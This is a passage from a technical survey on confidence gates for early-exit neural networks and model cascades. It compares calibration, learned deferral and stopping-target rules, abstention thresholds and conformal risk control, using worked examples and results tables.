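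Bajpai and Hanawal make the same diagnosis as Pacheco and colleagues. They also expect overconfidence to be worst at early layers, which the MSDNet measurements do not show. Their remedy is a hardness classifier rather than calibration. In a two-class task such as labelling reviews, dividing the scores by a temperature cannot change the order of the confidences at an exit. If a wrong answer has confidence 0.90 and a right answer has 0.85, the wrong answer will still have the higher confidence after scaling. The hardness classifier can reverse that order because it uses information in the hidden state that the confidence does not contain.

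## The view that calibration is the wrong target

The hardness classifier of Bajpai and Hanawal identifies inputs that the network will probably get wrong. A gate that saves computation must also predict whether more computation would help, because some wrong answers stay wrong however long the network runs. Calibrated confidence gives the chance that the current answer is right, but not the chance that a later exit or a larger model would do better. Some researchers therefore conclude that calibration, however good, is the wrong target.

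### When a larger model is worth calling

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible gate for a cascade of a small and a large model. Both models are fixed, so the gate only chooses which inputs to pass to the large model. Let $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_2(x)$ be the chances that the small and large models, respectively, answer input $x$ correctly, and let $c$ be the penalty for calling the large model, in units of error.

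As in the derivation of the cost-based threshold, the gate compares the expected loss of keeping an input, $1-\eta_1(x)$, with that of deferring it, $1-\eta_2(x)+c$. But here the large model's accuracy may differ from input to input. Deferring is better when

$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c .$$

The gate decides about each input separately, so a rule that is best for every input is also best overall. The same rule applies if an operator caps the share of inputs sent to the large model, for instance at 30%, and $c$ is then the value at which that share reaches the cap.

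Take a price of 0.05 and two invented photographs:

| Photograph | Small model right | Large model right | Gain | Loss if kept | Loss if deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Clear but unusual | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The small model should keep the blurred photograph and defer the clear one, for a total loss of 0.51. Suppose its confidence is perfectly calibrated, at 0.55 on the blurred photograph and 0.80 on the clear one. A threshold of 0.70 then defers the blurred photograph and keeps the clear one, for a total loss of 0.69. That is worse than never deferring (0.65) or always deferring (0.55). No threshold can achieve 0.51, because any threshold that defers the clear photograph also defers the blurred one.

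A wrong decision loses the difference between the gain and the penalty, which is 0.04 for the blurred photograph and 0.14 for the clear one. A gate's mistakes therefore matter little when the gain is close to the penalty.

Jitkrittum and colleagues extend the rule to any number of models, where the best choice is the one with the lowest sum of error and cost. The same reasoning applies to an early-exit network if each exit counts as a model. In the four-exit MSDNet from the tiger example, suppose every additional million operations counts as 0.0025 of an error. The costs beyond the first exit are then about 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. The chances of error below are invented.

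| | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional cost | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Tiger in snow: chance of error | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Tiger in snow: error plus cost | 0.60 | 0.32 | **0.15** | 0.16 |
| Hopeless photograph: chance of error | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Hopeless photograph: error plus cost | **0.97** | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

If a network first classifies a photograph of a tiger correctly at its third exit, the photograph should leave there. A photograph that no exit classifies correctly should leave at the first exit, but an ordinary confidence threshold sends it through the whole network because the classifiers' confidence is low at every exit.

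### When confidence is enough

In many cascades, a plain confidence threshold nevertheless works about as well as more elaborate methods. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain this by showing that confidence is as good as the best rule if ranking the inputs by $\eta_1$ gives the same order as ranking them by $\eta_1-\eta_2$.

Confidence works for deciding when to defer if the large model is equally accurate on all inputs, as the cost-based threshold assumes. This includes the classical problem of deferring at a fixed penalty to an expert who is always right. In fact, it is enough for the large model's chance of being right to rise more slowly than the small model's as inputs get easier. Confidence fails in the photograph example because the large model's chance rises by 0.43 from the blurred photograph to the clear one, while the small model's rises by only 0.25.

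Jitkrittum and colleagues tested confidence thresholding in a favourable case, pairing a 56-layer ResNet with a network of only two hidden units on handwritten digits. The ResNet is almost always right, and thresholding the small network's confidence was competitive with the learned rules they compared it to.

On ImageNet they also measured how often the small model was wrong while the large one was right, at each level of the small model's confidence. Treating the small model's lack of confidence as the chance of this event systematically overestimated it. Perfect calibration would not fix this. For example, if the small model is right on 55% of blurred photographs, the 45% it gets wrong include those that the large model also gets wrong.

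### Specialists, noisy labels and rare classes

The best rule depends on the large model's chance of being right, but running the large model to find out would defeat the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a small network to estimate the gain from deferring, using only the small model's answer, its ten highest probabilities and their entropy. They train the network on 5,000 held-out images from CIFAR-100 or 10,000 from ImageNet, after running both models on those images. In one version, the network learns to predict 1 if only the large model is right, −1 if only the small one is right, and 0 otherwise. In another, it learns to predict the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the true class.

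They tested these learned rules in settings where the condition for confidence to work well should not hold. In one experiment, the larger model was a dog specialist. Its training data contained all the dog images in ImageNet, which cover 119 classes, but only a small fraction of the other images. The small model had trained on everything. A confidence gate deferred any image on which the small model had low confidence, including cars and birds that the specialist could hardly recognise. The learned rules deferred mainly dogs and were more accurate, especially when only a few images could be deferred. When the larger model had also trained on all images, confidence was about as good as the learned rules.

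Noisy labels produce inputs on which both models fail. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The small model had low confidence on images from these classes, so a confidence gate deferred them, although the larger model could only guess too. The learned rules did not defer such images and used the deferral budget on others. They also did better than the confidence gate on a version of ImageNet in which 60% of the labels were wrong, and in a cascade of three models.

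In the last experiment, some classes had 500 training images and the rest only 50, while the test images were spread evenly over all classes. A 56-layer ResNet did better on the rare classes than an 8-layer one, so the learned rule that predicts which model is right deferred more images from those classes. The rule's advantage over confidence grew with the number of rare classes. This is a mild kind of distribution shift, because the images themselves looked no different from those in training.

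Learned rules also have problems. When the dog specialist was also trained on 8% of the other images, its strengths were harder to predict. The rule trained on which model was right then fitted its training images well but did poorly on new ones, even though its network had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units. If nothing in the small model's output indicates where the large model will fail, a learned rule can do little more than assume that the large model's error rate is constant, which makes the rule a confidence gate again.

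Using the large model's confidence in place of its accuracy is also risky. A specialist trained only on dogs was often highly confident about images without dogs. A gate that compares the two models' confidences could therefore send the specialist images it wasn't trained to classify.

Calibration may be useful even for estimating the gain from deferring. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, use it to divide questions between language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They run both models on held-out questions, calibrate both confidences, and sort the questions into bins by the small model's confidence. They then calculate how much higher the large model's average confidence is in each bin. The small model runs first on each new question, and its answer stands if its confidence falls in a bin where the large model had little advantage.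 Unlike an ordinary threshold, this method can keep the small model's answer even when its confidence is very low, if the large model was no better on such questions.

On all five datasets, which cover programming, mathematics, science and general knowledge, calibration improved the cascade's accuracy for a given share of questions kept by the small model. It made little difference on ImageNet, where the small model was already well calibrated. The benefit on language tasks makes sense because miscalibration can distort the comparison between models. If one model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points and the other's by 5, the difference between their confidences is off by 15 points, and this error can vary from bin to bin.

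But the held-out questions come with correct answers, so an operator could skip calibration and subtract the two models' measured accuracies in each bin. Because the bins depend only on the small model's confidence, the method would still treat a dog and a car alike if the small model were equally confident about both.

### Overconfident exits that did better

The evidence so far concerns cascades. In *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) tested the value of calibration in early-exit networks by deliberately making it worse. They calibrated each exit of an MSDNet on CIFAR-100 with its own temperature. They then made two more versions of the network, multiplying all the temperatures by 3 to make one underconfident and by 0.3 to make the other overconfident. All three versions gave the same answers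 at each exit and differed only in when they stopped. Kubaty and colleagues set the thresholds separately for each version, using the method of Huang and colleagues to meet a computational budget.

The overconfident version had a much higher ECE than the calibrated one, but it was more accurate with the same amount of computation. Kubaty and colleagues repeated the test on networks they had first calibrated with the methods of Meronen and colleagues, and the overconfident versions again did slightly better.

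The level of the confidence cannot explain this, because the thresholds adapt to it. The order can, because with more than two classes a temperature may change which of two inputs has the higher confidence at an exit. Dividing the raw scores by $T$ changes the top probability $p_r$ to

$$p_r^{(T)} = \frac{p_r^{1/T}}{\sum_l p_l^{1/T}} ,$$

which depends on all the other probabilities as well. Kubaty and colleagues give an example with four classes:

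| Image | Class probabilities | Confidence at $T=1$ | At $T=0.3$ | At $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.594 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.771 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.380 | 0.575 | 0.299 |

The temperature that calibrates an exit best does not necessarily rank its inputs best. If the budget allows one of the three images to stop, image A stops at a temperature of 1, but image B stops at 0.3. In image A the top class is barely more probable than the next one, while in image B it is twice as probable as any other class. A low temperature gives more weight to this lead over the runner-up. The lead may be a better sign that the network can stop, which would explain why the overconfident version performed better, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

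A further experiment distorted the confidence without changing the order. With $C$ classes, Kubaty and colleagues replaced each confidence $c$ by

$$\hat c = \tfrac{1}{C} + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{C}\right)\left(\frac{c-\frac1C}{1-\frac1C}\right)^{\alpha} .$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 10 turns a confidence of 0.90 into about 0.35, and setting it to 0.1 turns 0.50 into about 0.93. On CIFAR-100, both settings made the ECE far worse but left the accuracy at each budget practically the same.

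When thresholds are chosen to meet a budget, the order of the confidence scores alone determines which inputs stop early, so this result was almost certain. The experiment does show that ECE is a poor guide to the performance of such a network. This finding does not apply to a gate like that of Pacheco and colleagues, which uses the desired accuracy as the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the same distortions would keep nearly all inputs on the device or send nearly all of them to the cloud.

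### Why calibrated exits can be useless

In their 2026 paper, Kubaty and colleagues add a theoretical argument. A calibrated exit can be thought of as sorting inputs into groups and reporting how common each class is in the group. If $\Phi_m(x)$ is the group to which exit $m$ assigns input $x$, the exit gives class $y$ the probability

$$f^m_y(x) = P(y \mid \Phi_m(x)) .$$

When calibration is measured within the finest possible groups, each input is its own group, and a perfectly calibrated exit reports the true probability of each class for that input. If every exit did this, they would all give the same probabilities, and running more layers would be pointless. Perfect probabilities at every exit therefore cannot be the goal of an early-exit network, which exists because later exits are better.

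This ideal is much stricter than what advocates of calibration ask for. ECE can also be zero with coarse groups, and the argument is stronger there. Suppose an early exit puts 200 photographs, half of tigers and half of leopards, in one group and reports 0.5 for each animal. A later exit sorts them by coat pattern into two groups of 100, one with 90 tigers and 10 leopards and the other the reverse, and reports 0.9 for the more common animal in each. Both exits are perfectly calibrated, and accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. If the exits were swapped, both would still be perfectly calibrated, but the additional layers would reduce accuracy from 90% to 50%.

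Kubaty and colleagues prove that for more computation to help consistently, later calibrated exits may split the groups formed by earlier exits but may not mix inputs from different groups. Suppose the later exit sorts the photographs by background instead of coat pattern, and the group with snow contains 92 tigers and 8 leopards, while the other group contains 8 tigers and 92 leopards. Average accuracy rises to 92%, but a leopard in snow that the early exit classified correctly by its coat is now misclassified as a tiger. If the later exit used both coat and background, average accuracy could not fall within any of the earlier groups.

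They also prove that, given calibration and this structure, stopping is on average more likely to be right at each later exit. This is because finer groups make the current answer more likely to be right, and fewer exits remain that could correct it if it is wrong. The proof assumes that different exits err independently on the same input, but real exits tend to make the same mistakes.

An engineer could not build such a network from the theorem alone. Kubaty and colleagues offer no method for making an exit's groups refine the earlier ones, and they say that measuring how fine the groups are would be nearly impossible for high-dimensional inputs such as images. For practical use, they propose predicting the stopping decision directly.

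### Predicting whether to stop

For each training input and exit, Kubaty and colleagues record whether stopping there would have been right. The target is 1 if the exit's answer is correct or if this exit and all later ones are wrong, and 0 otherwise. In a network with four exits it works as follows:

| Answers at exits 1 to 4 | Is the answer correct? | Is stopping right? |
|---|---|---|
| wrong, right, right, right | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
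| wrong, wrong, wrong, right | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| wrong, right, wrong, wrong | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

The two targets differ only when the current answer is wrong and no later exit can correct it. Kubaty and colleagues judge an exit by the AUROC of its score for the new target. They call this AUROC the early-exit failure prediction (EEFP) score.

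The EEFP score can differ greatly from the ordinary AUROC. In the earlier example of failure prediction, the right answers had confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and the wrong ones 0.70 and 0.50, for an AUROC of 0.83. Suppose a later exit would correct the wrong answer at 0.70, but none would correct the one at 0.50. The answer at 0.50 then counts as a positive case, along with the three right answers, and the one at 0.70 is the only negative case. The positive case has the higher confidence in only two of the four pairs, so the EEFP score is 0.50. Confidence is therefore no better than chance at deciding when to stop in this example, although it was fairly good at finding errors.

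To improve the score, they attach a small correcting network to each exit. It has two layers with 128 hidden units, and reads the five highest class probabilities from the current exit and every earlier one. It learns the stopping target from held-out images while the main network stays fixed. Its output replaces the confidence in the gate but does not change the exits' answers. In a ResNet that needs 4.65 billion operations, the correcting networks add about 0.001% to the computation.

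The results below compare the plain networks, the same networks with temperature scaling at each exit, and the same networks with the correction. ECE and EEFP are averaged over the exits.

| Network and data | Measure | Plain | Calibrated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy at 25% of full cost | 71.38% | 71.92% | 73.27% |
| | Accuracy at 50% | 75.01% | 75.30% | 75.66% |
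| | Accuracy at 75% | 75.48% | 75.46% | 75.58% |
| | ECE | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| | EEFP | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Accuracy at 25% of full cost | 39.67% | 39.40% | 40.18% |
| | Accuracy at 50% | 71.03% | 72.04% | 72.45% |
| | Accuracy at 75% | 80.19% | 80.34% | 80.41% |
| | ECE | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| | EEFP | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | Accuracy at 25% of full cost | 33.99% | 33.70% | 34.50% |
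| | Accuracy at 50% | 62.16% | 62.99% | 63.46% |
| | Accuracy at 75% | 76.88% | 77.49% | 77.57% |
| | ECE | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| | EEFP | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The corrected version of each network is the most accurate at every compute budget, although its ECE is several times that of the calibrated version. The advantage is largest for the MSDNet at a quarter of the full compute, where correction improves accuracy over the plain network by 1.9 points and calibration improves it by 0.5. At three quarters of the full compute the advantage nearly disappears, presumably because most images whose early misclassification can be fixed by later layers reach those layers anyway.

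The EEFP score follows these differences better than ECE does, but not perfectly. For EfficientNet, it is 0.76 with either calibration or correction, although their accuracy at a quarter of the computation differs by 0.8 points. One weakness is that AUROC weights all possible thresholds equally, including those that would not be sensible for a gate. Kubaty and colleagues tried evaluating only the thresholds actually used, on the inputs that had not yet left the network, but this separated good networks from bad ones less clearly.

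A high ECE is also weaker evidence against the corrected score than it seems. Suppose an exit is right on 60 of 100 images, later exits would correct 10 of the others, and no exit gets the remaining 30 right. Stopping is right for the 90 images that later exits would not correct, so a score that predicts this perfectly averages 0.90. The exit's accuracy is only 0.60, so the ECE is at least 0.30, even though the score could be perfectly calibrated as a probability that stopping is right. The dispute is therefore partly about which event the probability should refer to.

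### How much the new target contributes

The correcting network differs from temperature scaling in more than its target. It has thousands of fitted numbers instead of one, and it sees the runner-up classes and the earlier exits. To separate these effects, Kubaty and colleagues trained the same small network to predict plain correctness. They tested it in a 34-layer ResNet on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes:

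| Version | Accuracy at 25% of full cost | At 50% | At 75% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48.20% | 62.44% | 65.66% | 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling | 48.91% | 62.98% | 65.73% | 0.02 |
| Small network, trained on correctness | 49.12% | 63.49% | 66.58% | 0.01 |
| Small network, trained on the stopping target | 50.67% | 64.06% | 67.03% | 0.26 |

The clearest evidence for the new target is that the same network is more accurate at every budget when trained on the stopping target than when trained on correctness, even though training on correctness gives the lowest ECE of all. At a quarter of the full compute, changing the target accounts for 1.55 of the 2.47 points gained. At the two higher budgets, the additional information and flexibility matter more than the target.

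The runner-up classes are an important part of that information. Given only the top probability from each exit, the correcting network reached 48.81% accuracy with a quarter of the computation, no better than temperature scaling. Adding the second-highest probability raised accuracy to 49.86%, and using all 200 classes brought no further gain. Including the earlier exits helped at the two higher compute budgets but not at the lowest, where an input has passed few exits and their predictions are still poor.

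These experiments do not support the stronger claim that calibration is useless or harmful. Kubaty and colleagues report accuracy at three budgets for eight combinations of network, training method and ordinary test images. Temperature scaling, which fits one number per exit, improved accuracy in 20 of these 24 comparisons. Its average gain over all 24 was 0.4 points, about a third of the correction's 1.2 points. It also raised the EEFP score slightly in every case, which means it usually improved the order. The overconfident MSDNet shows that a different temperature can do better still. But calibration sometimes worsens the order, and Kubaty and colleagues cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that it can make failure prediction worse.

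The stopping target also omits part of the optimal rule. It doesn't account for computation, so an input that only the last exit gets right has a target of 0 at every earlier exit, however much computation the remaining layers need. It also doesn't account for whether the network would stop at the exit with the right answer. If only the second exit is right, the target is to continue past the first, but the gate may then fail to stop at the second and return a wrong answer from the fourth. The operator can adjust for computation through the thresholds, but only roughly, because the score does not depend on how much further the input must go to reach a correct exit.

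Kubaty and colleagues expect their correction to work less well in cascades, where the next model may be hundreds of times larger and predicting its failures would take a powerful model. The overfitting that Jitkrittum and colleagues found with the dog specialist supports this expectation, although their learned rules worked well when the larger model's weaknesses followed a simple pattern.

### When no exit has the answer

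More computation cannot resolve every uncertainty. If a photograph shows both a tiger and a leopard, for example, the network cannot determine which of the two labels the annotator chose. Xia, Snell and Griffiths (2024), in *Early Exiting in Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that early-exit networks waste computation on such images. The usual exit rule uses total uncertainty, which includes the ambiguity of the image itself, so the network keeps processing an ambiguous image even when more computation would add little information about it.

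Xia and colleagues therefore have the network estimate its uncertainty separately, with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With two classes, a Dirichlet distribution averages 0.5 for each class whether its parameters are 50 and 50 or 1 and 1, so the confidence is 0.5 in both cases. The standard deviation is 0.05 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. The first indicates firm evidence that the image is evenly split between the classes, while the second indicates hardly any evidence at all. Only in the second case is there a good reason to continue to later layers. With this approach, a larger share of ambiguous images left the network early. Meronen and colleagues distinguish the same two kinds of uncertainty, but their confidence combines them, so an ambiguous image still looks like one that needs more layers.

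The stopping target of Kubaty and colleagues is 1 at every exit for an image that no exit can classify correctly, as it is for an image that the first exit classifies correctly. A high score can therefore mean either that the answer is right or that no exit can get it right. In the second case, stopping early saves computation but gives no reason to trust the answer.

In their own robustness test, they trained a ResNet and its correcting networks on photographs and tested them on other kinds of pictures of the same classes. On rough drawings, accuracy was about 2% at every budget, and the corrected score had an ECE of 0.76. Since hardly any answers were right, an ECE that high means the average score was close to 0.8. These high scores were reasonable as a signal to stop, since continuing would rarely have helped. But a system that used the same score to decide which answers a person should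 check would have let nearly all of these wrong answers through unchecked. The calibrated confidence was also too high on the drawings, but by much less, with an ECE of 0.34.

A system that can decline to answer should treat a hopeless input differently from both an easy one and a hard one. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) gives each model in a cascade of language models two confidence thresholds. The model answers if its confidence is above the higher threshold and passes the question to the next model if its confidence is between the two. If its confidence is below the lower threshold, the whole cascade abstains and leaves the question to a person. The last model can only answer or abstain.

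Early abstention works because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions. Zellinger and colleagues illustrate the saving with a large model that would abstain on 30% of questions. Suppose the small models' confidence identifies a fifth of these in advance, and one in five early abstentions is on a question the large model would have answered. The cascade then abstains early on 7.5% of all questions, at about a tenth of the usual cost per question. Total cost falls by nearly 7%, while the share of unanswered questions rises from 30% to 31.5%.

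To compare cascades, they add up wrong answers, computation and abstentions, with weights for how much the user minds each:

$$\text{loss} = P(\text{wrong answer}) + \lambda_c\,E[\text{cost}] + \lambda_a\,P(\text{abstention}) .$$

The thresholds were optimized for many combinations of two weights, $\lambda_c$ for cost and $\lambda_a$ for abstention. Across six benchmarks, letting every model abstain, rather than only the last, reduced cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average. The abstention rate rose by 4.1%, and the overall loss fell by 2.2%. The benefit was greatest for users who care a lot about cost and little about abstentions.

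Individual results vary widely around the averages. The loss fell by 24% with Llama models of 1 billion and 405 billion parameters on a summarisation task, but rose by 12% with Qwen models of 32 billion and 72 billion parameters on school mathematics. Zellinger and colleagues tuned the thresholds on only about 300 examples, so some of this variation is probably noise. The size of the models also matters, because abstaining early saves little when the next model costs only about twice as much. Their gate uses ordinary confidence, calibrated with a logistic regression, so calibrated confidence with a second threshold can provide part of the benefit of the stopping target. The second threshold lets the system abstain on a hopeless question instead of giving a wrong answer.

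## The view that a guaranteed threshold matters more than calibrated confidence

A threshold tuned on a few hundred examples, as Zellinger and colleagues' were, can do worse on later inputs. Researchers who hold the third view leave the confidence as it is and choose the threshold differently. They measure on held-out data how much quality would be lost at each threshold, add a margin for sampling error, and pick the lowest threshold whose loss stays within the user's limit. This procedure, called risk control, has a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the confidence is wrong.

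### One limit for a whole text

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) applied risk control to language models that generate text. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally runs all of its layers for each. The researchers let an eight-layer model, T5, stop at a different layer for each token. To see how much computation this could avoid, they first made it stop at the earliest layer whose top token matched the last layer's. A real gate could not use this rule, because it requires the last layer's output. Under the rule, the model needed an average of 1.53 layers per token to summarise news articles. Its summaries scored 38.24 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, against 38.32 for the full model.

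Even with perfectly calibrated confidence, a user would not know how good such a summary is, because the confidence applies to a single token and the user cares about the finished text. A wrong token near the start can spoil everything after it, while another change may be harmless. Schuster and colleagues' example of a harmless change is calling a concert "long and wonderful" instead of "wonderful and long". They therefore run the model on held-out prompts at each candidate threshold and measure the quality of the complete texts.

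The user can choose between two limits. One caps the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text, and requires only prompts. The other caps how much worse the early-exit text scores against reference answers than the full model's text does, so it requires those answers too. For either limit, the user also sets the probability with which it must hold, which was 95% in the experiments.

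The search starts at the highest threshold and tests at each step whether the true average loss could exceed the limit $\delta$. If the measured loss on $n$ prompts is $\hat E$, and is below the limit, a simple version of the test calculates

$$p = e^{-2n(\delta-\hat E)^2} .$$

A small $p$ means that a threshold with a true loss above the limit would rarely have a measured loss this low. The search keeps lowering the threshold as long as $p$ is at most 0.05, and returns the last one that passed. It must stop at the first failure, because someone who tested many thresholds and kept any that passed would eventually accept a bad one by luck. With a limit of 5%, a threshold passes only if its measured loss is at most 1.1% on 1,000 prompts, or 3.6% on 8,000. Schuster and colleagues use a tighter formula in practice, but it also requires a wider margin when there are fewer prompts.

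### The loss from stopping early

Jazbec and colleagues applied risk control to image networks and made it less wasteful for text. In *Fast yet Safe*, they define the loss from a threshold $\lambda$ as the average difference

$$R(\lambda) = E\left[\ell(\hat y_\lambda, y) - \ell(\hat y_L, y)\right],$$

where $\hat y_\lambda$ is the answer with early exits, $\hat y_L$ the full model's answer and $y$ the true one. In classification, $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An input therefore counts as 1 if only the full model is right and −1 if only the early exit is right.

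Without labels, the full model's answer takes the place of the true one, and every disagreement counts as 1. The following made-up case with 100 photographs compares these two losses with a third, in which negative values become zero:

| Result | Photographs | Loss with labels | Negative values set to zero | Loss without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the full model right | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
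| Only the early exit right | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 3% | 6% | 15% |

Early exits lower accuracy by three points here. Measuring the loss without labels saves annotation work but gives 15%, because it also penalises early exits for correcting the full model and for making a different mistake. Schuster and colleagues set negative losses to zero because their test needs losses between 0 and 1. With a limit of 5%, they would reject this threshold, although its real loss is 3%. Jazbec and colleagues adapted the statistics to allow negative losses.

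Risk control can also protect the quality of the confidence itself, though only relative to the last layer. The loss for this uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted class probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). Limiting the increase in this score keeps the exits' probabilities from becoming much worse than the last layer's.

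### From measured loss to threshold

Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the average loss on $n$ held-out examples, $B$ the largest loss that one input can have, and $\epsilon$ the user's limit. Jazbec and colleagues choose

$$\hat\lambda = \min\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \epsilon\right\}.$$

The formula adds one imaginary example with the worst possible loss and requires the average over all $n+1$ examples to stay within the limit. The imaginary example stands for the next input, whose loss is unknown. Solving for the measured loss gives

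$$\hat R(\lambda) \le \frac{(n+1)\,\epsilon - B}{n} .$$

If the limit is 5% and the largest possible loss is 1, the measured loss can be at most $(5.05-1)/100 = 4.05\%$ with 100 examples and $(50.05-1)/1000 = 4.905\%$ with 1,000. With 19 examples, it cannot exceed zero. If no threshold qualifies, the network runs all its layers.

This guarantee holds on average over all the held-out samples that the operator might have drawn. If many operators each drew their own 100 examples and applied the formula, one might get an unusually easy sample, choose too low a threshold and lose 7% on later inputs, while another might lose 3%. The guarantee is that their average loss is at most 5%, or $E[R(\hat\lambda)] \le \epsilon$.

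An operator with only one sample may prefer a stronger guarantee, that the loss stays within the limit with a probability of, say, 90%:

$$P\left(R(\hat\lambda) \le \epsilon\right) \ge 0.9 .$$

For the stronger guarantee, Jazbec and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the true loss at every threshold. They choose the lowest threshold where the bound is below the limit and remains below it at all higher thresholds. This guarantee needs a wider margin than the average guarantee. With a 5% limit and a loss of either 0 or 1 for each example, an exact binomial calculation allows 1 loss in 100 examples or 40 in 1,000. The average guarantee allows 4 in 100 or 49 in 1,000.

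### A gap in the average guarantee

The formula for the average guarantee comes from conformal risk control. The original proof of that method assumes that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any single input. Early-exit networks break this assumption whenever a later layer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Jazbec and colleagues therefore assume only that raising the threshold never increases the *average* loss, and argue that the guarantee still holds.

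*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses a counterexample which shows that this weaker assumption is not enough. The paper does not discuss early exits, but this version of its example does, using the numbers above. Suppose that each of 100 thresholds has a true loss of 10%, that running the full model has a loss of zero, and that the results at different thresholds are independent. The average loss then never rises with the threshold. Each of the 100 thresholds has a 2.4% chance of passing, which requires at most 4 losses in 100 examples. The probability that at least one passes is 91%, and the formula then selects one that passed. The expected loss is therefore 9.1%, nearly twice the limit.

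Aldirawi and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the excess. With 100 candidate thresholds and losses between 0 and 1, it is at most 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 held-out examples and 1.8 points for 10,000. The excess in real early-exit networks is probably far smaller, because neighbouring thresholds stop most inputs at the same exits and so give similar results. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) contains a result that fits this intuition, which is that the excess is small if leaving out one held-out example hardly changes the loss at the chosen threshold.

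The high-probability version does not have this gap, since its proof requires only that the average loss never rises with the threshold. This is still an assumption about the network, because raising the threshold sends only some inputs to later layers, and those layers could do worse on these inputs even if they do better overall. The search that Schuster and colleagues use is valid without this assumption, although it saves little computation unless higher thresholds generally lower the loss.

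### Savings and observed losses

Jazbec and colleagues tested both guarantees on four early-exit networks for ImageNet. The table gives the reduction in the average exit layer compared with always using the last layer, averaged over the four networks.

| Guarantee | Held-out images | With labels, limit 1% | With labels, limit 5% | Without labels, limit 1% | Without labels, limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
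| On average | 100 | 47% | 61% | 34% | 51% |
| With 90% probability | 100 | 0% | 46% | 0% | 38% |
| On average | 1,000 | 50% | 64% | 39% | 52% |
| With 90% probability | 1,000 | 38% | 60% | 31% | 50% |

The stronger guarantee greatly reduces savings with 100 images but reduces them by only a few points with 1,000 if the limit is 5%. At a limit of 1%, 100 images are too few, because a threshold that loses 1% of answers has a 37% chance of showing no loss in 100 images. A perfect result is therefore weak evidence that the threshold meets the limit. The average guarantee saves 47% with the same limit and number of images, although it permits a measured loss of only 0.01%. Presumably the images that only the early exit classifies correctly offset the losses.

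On new images, the average loss over 100 random divisions of the data into held-out and test images stayed within the limit for every network, limit and type of loss. These averages test the average guarantee directly, but they do not show how often a single division exceeded the limit, which the stronger guarantee concerns.

The next task was to label every pixel in street photographs from the Cityscapes collection, using a network with four exits, 400 held-out images and 100 test images. The loss was the decrease in overlap between the predicted and true regions. Under the stronger guarantee, with the average confidence over all pixels as the score, the savings were 6% at a loss limit of 1%, 34% at 5% and 54% at 10%. When the limit applied to the Brier score instead, the savings fell to 0%, 14% and 43%. Observed losses again stayed within the limits.

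Jazbec and colleagues used a larger T5 model to repeat Schuster and colleagues' experiments on summarizing news and answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. With 100 or 1,000 held-out examples, their method skipped more layers than the earlier one under the same 90% guarantee, especially with 100, and the losses stayed within the limits. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) applies risk control to how long a language model reasons before answering.

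### A poor score makes the network slower

These guarantees on the loss from early exits hold even when the confidence score is poor. If the score were random, stopping early would cause too much loss at almost any threshold, so the network would run nearly all its layers. Schuster and colleagues compared three scores under the same limits on loss. The first is the difference between the two highest token probabilities. The second is the similarity between the hidden states of two successive layers, based on the idea that a state that has stopped changing can already be used for prediction. The third comes from a small classifier trained to predict whether the current layer's top token matches the last layer's.

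| Limit on the extra loss | Score | Summaries: layers per token (of 8) | Translation | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Probability difference | 3.75 | 3.19 | 1.65 |
| | Hidden-state similarity | 7.97 | 7.68 | 3.13 |
| | Trained classifier | 6.49 | 5.05 | 3.36 |
| 5% | Probability difference | 1.73 | 1.96 | 1.65 |
| | Hidden-state similarity | 5.22 | 2.72 | 2.00 |
| | Trained classifier | 2.30 | 3.08 | 2.59 |

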